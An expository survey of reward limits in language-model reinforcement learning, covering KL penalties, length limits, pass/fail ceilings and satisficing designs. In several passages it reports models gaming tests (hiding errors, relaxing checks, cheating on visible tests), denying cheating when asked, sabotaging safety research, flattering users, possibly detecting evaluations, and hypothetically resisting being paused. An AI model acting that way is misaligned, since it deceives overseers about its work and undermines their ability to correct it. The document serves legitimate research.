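In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave a model general information about cheating, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including by trying to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. A false pass earned the same reward in both versions, so the size of the reward can't explain the difference. The study shows what can happen when a model learns to cheat, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the information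 about cheating.

Models that have finished training also cheat when all they can gain is having their work accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

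Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, and that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate.

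| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The table doesn't rank reward designs, because the developers don't publish the rewards they trained these models on. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate might come from better checkers, penalties for cheating, separate safety training or several of these together. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and nobody outside the company can say whether their rewards differed. Besides cases where a model fooled a checker, the tracker counts cases where an agent crossed boundaries it should have respected, which a model might do for reasons unrelated to how its training scored a pass.

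A low rate of cheating can also have more than one explanation. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Such a model might behave well in a test where it expects cheating to be penalized, and badly elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from learning them in training, but a model could still recognize that it is being tested.

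Measurements of cheating can also be wrong because evaluators usually rely on people or AI judges to spot it, and both can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building opportunities to cheat into coding tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of a reward ceiling. They would train two copies of a model on the same flawed tasks, one with pass/fail rewards and one with graded rewards, and count how often each took an opportunity to cheat.

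### How success makes a checker harder to audit

If the ceiling can't correct the checker, developers have to test the checker itself. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how a natural way to test it stops working as the model improves.

In some tasks, a response has to meet two conditions, such as giving the right answer and putting it in the required format, and a separate checker scores the format. To audit the checker, the developer collects fresh responses from the current model and measures how well the format score separates full successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

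Let q be the share of failures that already have the right format and fail only on the answer. The AUC is then

(1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross,

where A_own measures how well the checker separates successes from format failures, and A_cross how well it separates successes from correctly formatted wrong answers. A perfect format checker has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 0.5, because format carries no information about which of two well-formatted answers is right. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2, which falls as the model masters the format.

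Cieślak and Łubiński measured this on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98% and the share of full successes from 30% to 65%. The share of failures that were correctly formatted, q, rose from 0.16 to 0.96, so the AUC of a perfect format checker would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52. The real checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still recognized format failures almost perfectly.

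A developer who took the falling score at face value might retrain the checker on the model's latest responses, which can make the checker worse. If the labels record overall success, the checker learns to predict the answer's correctness as well as its format. Even with correct format labels, the latest responses give it few format failures to learn from. In experiments with electrocardiogram data, retraining on overall success made the checker worse at recognizing failures the current model rarely produced, and the responses it then helped select broke more rules. Keeping older failures in the data prevented this. Cieślak and Łubiński also recommend testing each checker on failures of the condition it checks.

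They study the quality of checkers rather than cheating, and they don't claim that any developer runs exactly this loop. But a checker that has lost the ability to recognize failures will pass more outputs that should fail, and a pass/fail reward gives each of those outputs full reward.

### What a ceiling does achieve

The ceiling is still useful because it removes the incentive to pile up score. With an unbounded reward model, a policy can keep increasing its reward by exploiting the same flaw more heavily, as happened in the PPO runs that ended in jargon. With a pass/fail checker, once a response has passed by exploiting a flaw, exploiting it further doesn't increase the reward.

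Graded rewards don't have this built-in stop under GRPO because its normalization magnifies small differences, as it did with PAR. If four of eight answers score 0.99 and four score 0.98, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if four had passed and four had failed, even if the 0.01 difference is only noise in the scorer.

A pass/fail reward is also simpler to check because it has only two error rates, the share of bad responses it passes and the share of good ones it fails. If a developer examines 300 randomly chosen passes and finds no false ones, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of all passes are false. For a graded score, the developer would need to know its accuracy at each level, particularly near the top. As with a reward cap, the sample has to come from the current policy.

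For similar reasons, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a pass/fail reward to reduce false statements. A response scores 1 if a comparison with retrieved documents finds no contradictions, and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that this avoids the complexity of designing a graded score and gives a less noisy signal. A response that says very little would also score 1, so the method relies on a KL penalty to preserve the correct answers that the original model would have given.

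The case for graded rewards is that they can teach a model before it has solved anything. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, compares a pass/fail reward to two flat plateaus with a cliff between them. If all eight answers fail, a graded score can still favour the one that came closest. The same work considers pass/fail adequate when the model already succeeds sometimes, and warns that a model can raise its score on a graded proxy without getting better at the task.

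Direct comparisons have found little difference in final performance between pass/fail and partial-credit rewards. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using tools. One version earned a reward only for exactly matching the correct answer, and the other earned partial credit for overlapping words. Their average exact-match scores across five benchmarks were 48.0 and 48.2, respectively. Partial credit raised scores by 1.2 and 1.8 points on two benchmarks that require combining several facts, so it must have lowered them by about two points in total on the other three.

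*R3S* (2026) compared rewards for translating mathematics problems out of English. The pass/fail version accepted a translation if the model could solve the translated problem at least once, while the graded version gave only half credit if the model solved it much less often than the original. The pass/fail version averaged 47.4% on a multilingual benchmark and the graded one 46.8%, a difference small enough to be noise.

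*Echo-N1* (2025) is more informative about overoptimization. It trained a model for empathetic conversation, using a reward model that estimates the probability that a response is better than a reference answer. Converting that probability to discrete values gave better results than using it directly, and delayed reward hacking. The paper suggests that a coarse judgement is closer to how people compare answers and harder to exploit than a fine-grained score. Reward hacking still occurred eventually, because the policy found responses that the reward model wrongly judged to be better.

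## Which limits survive when training is scaled up

In training recipes published between December 2024 and November 2026, many teams removed the KL penalty from reasoning training as their runs grew longer. Several developers have also replaced ceilings on reward with finer scoring. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi all still used length limits in 2026, so developers don't drop every limit when they want more capability.

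### How the KL penalty went

The GRPO formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes a KL penalty, which Lambert describes as part of the standard implementation. DeepSeek kept the penalty for its reasoning model R1. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that the policy can move far from the reference policy over thousands of training steps, so DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy.

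Moving the reference policy loosens the limit considerably. Each time training restarts from the best policy with the same β, it multiplies each response's probability by another factor of exp(reward / β). After k rounds the factor is exp(k × reward / β), the same as after one round with a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at a β of 1 therefore allow as much movement as one round at 0.1.

ByteDance and Tsinghua removed the KL penalty altogether in March 2025. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. This argument is incomplete, since the penalty is meant to prevent that movement. It holds only if the developer trusts the reward enough to want the model to move. DAPO had some basis for that trust, because it also replaced the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer.

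The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that tests by the Open-Reasoner-Zero project suggested large-scale training could do without the penalty for diverging from the reference policy, which also limited how much responses grew in length. When the Skywork-OR1 team applied the penalty to a seven-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, the divergence soon fell towards zero, meaning that the policy stayed almost where it began, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition stopped improving. Mistral dropped the penalty from its Magistral models in June 2025, saying that keeping a copy of the reference policy in memory took more computation than it was worth.

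By the end of 2025, whether to use the penalty, and how strongly, depended on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its formula but reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *DeepTool* (2026), a smaller recipe for teaching models to use tools, also includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model with about a trillion parameters, has no penalty term in its objective.

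Moonshot's objective in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) penalizes movement away from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, and ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since then. Like PPO's clipping, both methods limit the size of each step but not how far the policy moves over the whole run. Xiaomi also limits steps, but its range for the ratio of new to old probability started at 0.2 to 5, much looser than the 0.8 to 1.2 that PPO often uses.

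### Where removing it did harm

Some teams found that they needed the KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. A coefficient that small can hardly have kept the model close to the reference policy. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty has exp(10,000) times the reference policy's odds of being correct, enough to make a one-in-a-billion success practically certain. The penalty must have helped by steadying the updates during training.

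*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 for open-ended tasks, which is nearly as permissive when rewards are on a similar scale. The survey also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as projects that kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

The penalty more clearly protects the model when the reward is poor. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for its own certainty, with no outside check on whether its code works, so the model can raise its reward simply by becoming more confident. A penalty coefficient of 0.005 slowed the rise in certainty and the loss of variety in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It lessened the smaller model's collapse but didn't stop it.

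### A penalty that did not match its formula

DeepSeek's 2025 work also uncovered a fault in the penalty as GRPO users had been computing it. Training can't average over every possible response, so it estimates KL divergence from sampled tokens. With u standing for a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy, the usual estimate is

u − log u − 1.

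This estimate gives the right value for the divergence on average, but training uses its slope, which is wrong. The slope with respect to the logarithm of the token's current probability is 1 − u. It is −999 for a token that the policy now uses a thousand times less often than the reference policy did (u = 1,000), but only 0.999 for a token that it uses a thousand times more often.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. At the start of an update, this makes the two slopes −6.9 and 6.9. Without the correction, the penalty pushed abandoned tokens back up about 145 times too strongly and restrained newly favoured tokens at about a seventh of the correct strength. DeepSeek reports that the oversized pushes made training noisy and sometimes unstable.

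Averaged over many samples, the uncorrected term reduces the KL divergence computed with responses drawn from the reference policy, rather than from the policy being trained. This divergence grows more when responses common under the reference policy become rare than when rare ones become common. In the earlier four-response example, raising the overrated response D from 1% to 50% produces a divergence of 0.64 nats by this measure, compared with 1.61 by the intended one. Experiments that found the GRPO penalty useless or harmful may therefore have used a faulty version of it. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward instead, which avoids this error.

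### Length limits became more selective

Length limits have lasted because they save money. Every extra token requires computation, in training and again each time someone uses the model. But the limits can reduce useful reasoning, and developers have spent two years trying to avoid that.

One approach is to raise the limit on response length in stages. DeepScaleR (February 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, then 16,000, then 24,000. The short limit reduced the compute needed for early training and taught the model to reason in fewer tokens. The later limits allowed longer reasoning on harder problems.

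A length penalty that doesn't adjust for difficulty can hurt performance. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which made its developers suspect reward hacking. They added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward by 16,000. Responses became much shorter, but accuracy on the test of learning from context fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, so at least some of the added length had been useful. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a similar problem at the strongest setting of its own penalty, where the pressure to shorten answers limited the model's improvement. At a third of that strength, the model kept most of the gain and still wrote much shorter answers.

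Moonshot had used length penalties since *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), where they helped turn a long-reasoning model into a briefer one. It later found that models trained under rigid token budgets kept their reasoning short even when allowed more tokens, so they couldn't make good use of the extra room. For Kimi K2.5, it addressed this with Toggle, a method that alternates between two training phases. In one, a correct answer that exceeds the budget gets no reward if the model already solves that problem more often than a set threshold. In the other, the budget doesn't apply. Toggle cut output by 25 to 30 percent on an earlier Kimi model, with little effect on performance.

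Xiaomi's length penalty for MiMo-V2.6 similarly applies only to correct answers, and only on problems where the pass rate is above a minimum. It compares each answer's length with a reference length taken from the model's other correct answers to the same problem. Suppose the reference length is 10,000 tokens, the tolerance is 20%, and the deduction grows evenly from zero at 12,000 tokens to a maximum of half a point at 20,000. A correct answer of 16,000 tokens then loses a quarter of a point, and one of 40,000 tokens loses half a point. Because the deduction is capped, a long correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one.

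Xiaomi reports that this penalty improved generalization and slowed the growth in response length. Total token use still rose over the run, as did benchmark scores.

DeepSeek has made the length limit adjustable. In 2025 it trained Speciale, an experimental variant of V3.2, with a reduced length penalty to test the effect of longer reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then combining them into one model with three effort settings. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. In these systems, how strict the limit is depends on how much reasoning the user wants.

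### Longer runs and the end of early stopping

Training runs now continue far past the point at which early RLHF runs overoptimized. In 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, and the model kept improving. The project kept the KL penalty but periodically reset the reference policy. Each reset loosens the penalty, as with R1. DeepSeek trained V3.2 for thousands of steps. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, whose score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

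ScaleRL, a study led by researchers at Meta in October 2025, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how gains from reinforcement learning depend on computation. Performance followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off, and the early part of a run predicted the later part fairly well. A developer with such a curve can stop training when further gains no longer justify the expense. A fall in true reward would be a separate reason to stop, but a curve fitted to the checker's results wouldn't reveal it.

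The older kind of stopping rule survived where the reward came from a learned model. DeepSeek trained R1 for 1,700 steps in its last reinforcement-learning stage but used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The rest of the reward came mostly from rules.

### Ceilings give way to finer scoring

Developers can replace a reward model whose high scores are unreliable instead of clipping those scores. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying it avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning training because they "may suffer from reward hacking" at large scale. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek trained V4 with a reward model that uses a rubric to reason about a response, instead of the usual kind that outputs only a number. DeepSeek says this change produced more robust scores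 with fewer human labels. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to the quirks of any one.

Xiaomi went further and began to give different rewards to answers that passed. For some coding tasks with high pass rates, MiMo-V2.6's reward is the test result multiplied by two scores, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the model worked. A failed attempt still receives 0, while a pass with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 receives 0.72. OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, has a similar form.

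For most other coding tasks, an AI grader ranks the passing solutions and shifts advantage from the worse ones to the better ones. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, each with an advantage of 0.75 before any division by the standard deviation. If the grader gives them quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 1.0 and 0.5, which still add up to 1.5. The advantages of the six failures don't change.

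Xiaomi compared training with and without this grader on the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model. Without it, responses grew quickly, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. The model also wrote code that hid errors or relaxed checks to pass the tests. With the grader, the pass rate kept rising and the model tended to make smaller, more precise changes. The pass/fail reward had given all passing solutions the same score, which allowed bad habits to develop, and distinguishing among passing solutions improved both capability and quality. This was one comparison on one model, and the grader could also cancel the reward for confirmed cheating, so better ranking may not explain the whole effect.

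Rubrics can also reach their ceiling. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alternated on a fixed schedule between training Qwen3-8B to answer prompts and training it to write rubrics. After 200 steps, 32% of the groups they tested had identical rewards for every response, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The share was 27% to 29% over the next three measurements and 44% after 1,000 steps.

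RACE replaces the schedule with a trigger. When enough groups have high average rewards with little spread, and this persists, RACE pauses training on answers and trains the rubric writer to separate responses that the old rubric scored almost equally. It resumes training on answers when the rubrics stop improving. It also checks whether the responses are nearly identical, since a new rubric can't help with those. RACE had the highest average of the methods compared and beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks.

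The old rubric determines which response the retrained rubric should score higher. If the old rubric slightly favoured one response because of noise in the judge's scores, the rubric writer is rewarded for turning that small difference into a clear gap. RACE improved agreement with two outside tests of judging ability, so the old orderings can't have been mostly noise. The rubric writer's reward is capped, reaching its maximum once the new rubric separates the two responses by as much as the old one did, or by 0.05 if the old gap was smaller.

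Researchers have introduced at least one new limit because it seems to help models learn. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives each prompt a fixed total reward, which the passing answers share equally. If one answer in eight passes, it earns 1, and if four pass, each earns 0.25.

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass, GRPO | Advantage of each pass, fixed budget | Advantage of each fail, GRPO | Advantage of each fail, fixed budget |
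|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 0.88 | −0.38 | −0.13 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −1.00 | −0.13 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.02 | −2.65 | −0.13 |

Unlike GRPO, the fixed budget gives little weight to nearly solved problems. The paper reports gains but states that its tests don't separate the effects of the method's parts.

### When one reward weakens another

A limit can also become less effective while it is still in place. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

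A modest increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training favour flattery over candour, even if the reward for candour remains. For illustration, suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' ratings score the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the ratings have 30% of the total weight, the candid reply wins by 0.25 points. At 45%, it loses by about 0.13.

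OpenAI's checks before the release also didn't stop the update. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that would have blocked the launch. It has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to hold back a model. The case shows that how much a fixed component reward limits behaviour depends on the other rewards the developer adds, not that a developer gave up safety for capability.

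### The recipes compared

| Limit | Recipe | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Loosened by moving the reference policy | Long runs take the policy far from its start |
| KL penalty | *DAPO*, March 2025 | Removed | Reasoning models move far from their start anyway |
| KL penalty | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 2025 | Removed | Unnecessary, and held back longer responses |
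| KL penalty | Skywork-OR1, 2025 | Removed | Kept the policy from exploring |
| KL penalty | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, April 2025 | Kept at 0.0001 | Training collapsed without it |
| KL penalty | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | Corrected, and set by domain | Mathematics can do better with little or none |
| Length | DeepScaleR, February 2025 | Raised in three stages | Cheap early training, then room for harder problems |
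| Length | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Speciale variant | Loosened | To explore longer reasoning |
| Length | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, February 2026 | Alternated with phases without a budget | Rigid budgets prevented good use of extra tokens |
| Length | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Kept, with a different strength for each effort setting | To offer different amounts of reasoning |
| Length | *MiMo-V2.6*, October 2026 | Kept for problems with high enough pass rates | Better generalization and slower growth in tokens |
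| Duration | ProRL, 2025 | Extended past 2,000 steps | The model kept improving |
| Duration | *DeepSeek-R1*, preference rewards | Kept to the last 400 steps | Risk of reward hacking |
| Reward-model scores | *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Replaced by a reasoning judge with rubrics | More robust scores from fewer human labels |
| Pass/fail ceiling | *MiMo-V2.6*, October 2026 | Replaced by quality scores among passes | Tests don't distinguish good passes from poor ones |
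| Rubric ceiling | Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | Rubric writer retrained when rewards level off | Equal rewards teach nothing |

### Why developers dropped the limits they dropped

Developers dropped the KL penalty but kept length limits and made them more selective, because shorter answers are useful in themselves, while staying close to the reference policy is useful only as protection against a bad reward. The simplest explanation is that developers drop limits that reduce capability. This fits Skywork-OR1's stalled scores, DeepSeek's results in mathematics and the accuracy lost to a blunt length penalty, but it doesn't explain why developers kept length limits.

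Teams dropped the KL penalty in mathematics and code, where checkers are most reliable. DeepSeek kept it at different strengths in other domains, and it was most useful in the experiments that rewarded a model's own certainty. This is roughly what would happen if better rewards made the penalty's protection unnecessary. DeepSeek's limit on preference rewards fits the same pattern.

Better rewards take a lot of work. Xiaomi had an AI agent look for ways to cheat in its coding environments, closed the gaps it found, and repeated this until the agent could find no more. The agent uncovered many exploits that had never appeared in training. Xiaomi still kept auditing throughout the run, and the cheating it confirmed stayed below 2% of attempts, not counting any that the graders missed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of that model's gains to better data and environments,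 since the training algorithm was unchanged. Developers seem to have shifted much of their effort from restraining the policy to making the reward harder to exploit.

The KL penalty may also never have done what people thought. The faulty gradient of GRPO's KL term supports this, as do the tiny coefficients that steady training without keeping the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues had already found that, in their setting, a penalty gave no more gold reward than stopping early at the same divergence. Removing such a penalty gives up little protection, which probably explains why so many teams did it without obvious harm.

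Better rewards best explain where developers dropped the penalty, and the penalty's flaws help explain why dropping it did so little harm. Developers had a reason to try because they wanted more capable models. None of the recipes isolates these causes. That would require comparing a corrected penalty with no penalty, on one task with a reliable checker and another with a poor one, using a measure of true reward not used in training.

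### What the leading laboratories don't publish

Most of these recipes come from developers of open-weight models, which trail the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three companies publish long accounts of how their models behave in tests, but not the full rewards used in training. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-5 on the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, but outsiders can't tell how heavily that product was weighted against other rewards. The GPT-4o case shows that the weighting of rewards can determine how a model behaves.

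Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leading laboratories still use KL penalties, where they cap rewards, or what makes them stop a run. As with the cheating rates, the models' behaviour doesn't answer these questions. Published recipes also come disproportionately from runs that worked. A team whose model got much worse after it removed a limit may have restored the limit without reporting the failure.

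## Whether these limits amount to satisficing

Reward caps and target levels resemble Simon's aspiration level, but satisficing could enter at three points. The training objective may contain an aspiration level, above which further reward doesn't count. The training process may stop once the model is good enough. Or the trained model may stop at a good enough result on tasks that were not in its training. None of these guarantees another; for example, a developer can cap the reward and keep training for months.

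For the safety of a finished system, the model's own behaviour matters most, and a limit on training is only indirect evidence about it.

### What each limit can support

| Limit | Aspiration level in the objective? | Does training stop at good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | No, every gain in reward still counts | No, it settles where a further gain costs more than it brings in |
| Minimum for an average | Yes, for that component | Only for that component |
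| Exact target for an average | Yes, and exceeding it is a fault | Only for that component |
| Reward cap | Yes, for each response | Only for responses that reach the cap |
| Saturating reward | No, a higher score always earns slightly more | No, but the incentive fades |
| Pass/fail reward | Yes, for each response | On solved problems, though developers often replace these with harder ones |
| Stopping rule | No | Only if the developer stops because the model is good enough |

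The table has no column for the trained model's behaviour because none of these limits settles it.

Most constrained methods still maximize a main objective, such as helpfulness in Safe RLHF or brevity in the methods that shorten reasoning. PPO-SAT comes closest to an exception because it has only targets. Even when a reward is fully capped, training still maximizes it, since the policy can keep raising its probability of reaching the cap.

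A developer who tries to stop training at the peak of true reward is looking for the best model the run can produce, so this isn't satisficing either.

### How a satisficer chooses

Shinriki and colleagues analyse a simple rule that shows how an aspiration level can change an agent's choices. An agent repeatedly picks among several options and values each one at

(its share of past trials) × (its average reward so far − the aspiration level).

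The agent then takes the option with the highest value. Suppose it has tried option A 80 times, for an average reward of 0.65, and option B 20 times, for an average of 0.75. With an aspiration level of 0.6, A is worth 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B is worth 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The agent stays with A, which is familiar and good enough, although B has the higher average. With an aspiration level of 0.8, neither option is good enough, so their values become −0.12 and −0.01, and the agent switches to B, which it knows less about.

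The two options have the same records in both cases, and only the aspiration level has changed. So one way to tell a satisficer from a maximizer is to find an aspiration level that changes its behaviour. Performing below its best isn't enough to make a model a satisficer. The rule also implies that a satisficer never stops exploring if no option can reach its aspiration level.

### SITAlign: thresholds without training

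*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's term "satisficing" directly to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above thresholds. It does this during text generation, without any training.

For each new token, SITAlign takes ten candidates from the model. It estimates the rewards each candidate would lead to, using continuations sampled from an existing model. It then calculates a Lagrange multiplier for each threshold and raises the probability of candidates with a high weighted total of estimated rewards. The calculation is approximate because solving the full problem at every token would take too long.

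The motivation comes from a pilot experiment in which the researchers sampled responses from Zephyr-7B-β, a small open-weight model, to prompts from a safety dataset. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. About 90% of the responses scoring above −12 passed, so the researchers argue that a response above that level needs no further improvement.

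The pilot supports the idea that returns diminish above some score, but a threshold of −12 would still admit roughly one harmful response in ten. That rate may be tolerable for rudeness but is clearly too high for instructions on making weapons. SITAlign's constraint also applies to the expected score over candidates for the next token, so a finished response can still fall below the threshold.

In the main test on the same dataset, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with a baseline model's. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness, the share of comparisons it won or tied, was 22.3% higher than the rate for a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the rewards. In a test that combined helpfulness with a threshold for humour, the margin was about 10%.

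However, the rival method scored higher on harmlessness. SITAlign had traded harmlessness beyond what its threshold required for more helpfulness. Different weights might have given the rival a similar trade-off, so the comparison doesn't establish that thresholds are better than weights. Raising the threshold reduced helpfulness, while harmlessness rose slightly and then levelled off.

By the definition used here, SITAlign satisfices on harmlessness and maximizes helpfulness. Its main objective, helpfulness, has no ceiling and can still be overoptimized, and the paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce overoptimization. SITAlign doesn't change the underlying model, so its results can't show whether training with thresholds produces a model that satisfices.

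### Agents designed around aspirations

A more thorough approach removes maximization from the agent's design. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several collaborators have worked on this in a project called SatisfIA. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an agent whose task is defined by a set of acceptable outcomes. Their example is a shopper who should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, but doesn't have to find the cheapest.

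The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of every consequence of every action. It uses this model to work out which expected totals it can still reach after each action. It picks one action freely, for example because it looks safe, and then mixes in others so that the expected total stays acceptable.

Suppose an agent's task is to earn five points on average. The action that looks safest can lead to an expected total of between seven and nine points, and another action can lead to between zero and two. The agent takes the first action 60% of the time and then aims for seven points. Otherwise, it takes the second action and aims for two. The average is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5. The agent repeats this procedure at every later step with its new aim.

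The algorithm guarantees that the expected total is acceptable whenever that is possible. But the agent in the example never aims for five points in any single run. A target for an average allows this, as it does in reward training. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce the variation between runs.

An agent whose task is to earn at least a given total reward starts out as a satisficer. The range of totals it accepts can then narrow from step to step until it excludes the highest achievable total. At that point the agent has to avoid maximizing, whereas a satisficer would still be allowed to maximize.

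Nobody seems to have published a trial of this design on a language model, and the project's principles help explain why. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* states that programmers must write the decision algorithm by hand rather than let it emerge from training, which rules out an agent made of a single large neural network. The project began with reinforcement learning, ran into problems with the learning algorithms, and switched to planning in small simulated environments.

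Planning of this kind also doesn't scale to text. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, and for a language model every partial text is a different situation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Dima and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that an agent with a single measure of success could learn the necessary quantities instead of calculating them. They also cite decision transformers, neural networks that aim for a specified total reward, as an existing learned design that doesn't maximize reward.

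### Whether bounded goals make milder systems

Much of this work rests on the hope that a system with a bounded goal has less reason to do anything extreme. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, draw the argument from biology. An animal keeps its temperature and food intake within a range, and exceeding that range harms what the animal is regulating. Such a goal has an optimal zone rather than endless room for improvement, which lowers the stakes of each goal and weakens the incentive for destructive behaviour.

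Dima and colleagues add a statistical argument that when many actions are adequate, an agent that picks one at random is very unlikely to pick one that is unusual in a harmful way. Quantilizers rely on the same idea.

Both arguments depend on features that an ordinary reward cap lacks. A biological range penalizes excess, but a cap does not, so an agent that needs 100 units and collects a million gets the same reward as one that stops at 100. As with quantilizers, choosing randomly among adequate actions protects least on the hardest tasks, where most of those actions may be harmful.

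Softening the maximization doesn't guarantee mild behaviour. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) analyses an agent that softly maximizes a measure of how much power people have. It predicts that such an agent might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it if doing so increased the measure.

### Whether a model pursues its training reward

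These arguments concern agents with a bounded goal, but training a language model on a bounded reward may not give it one. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning with algorithms such as PPO generally doesn't produce a model that seeks reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward.

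He reasons that the update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour, so the model needn't represent the reward at all. It could learn a liking for pizza, a habit of walking towards the kitchen or a rule about obeying instructions, provided that these led to reward in training.

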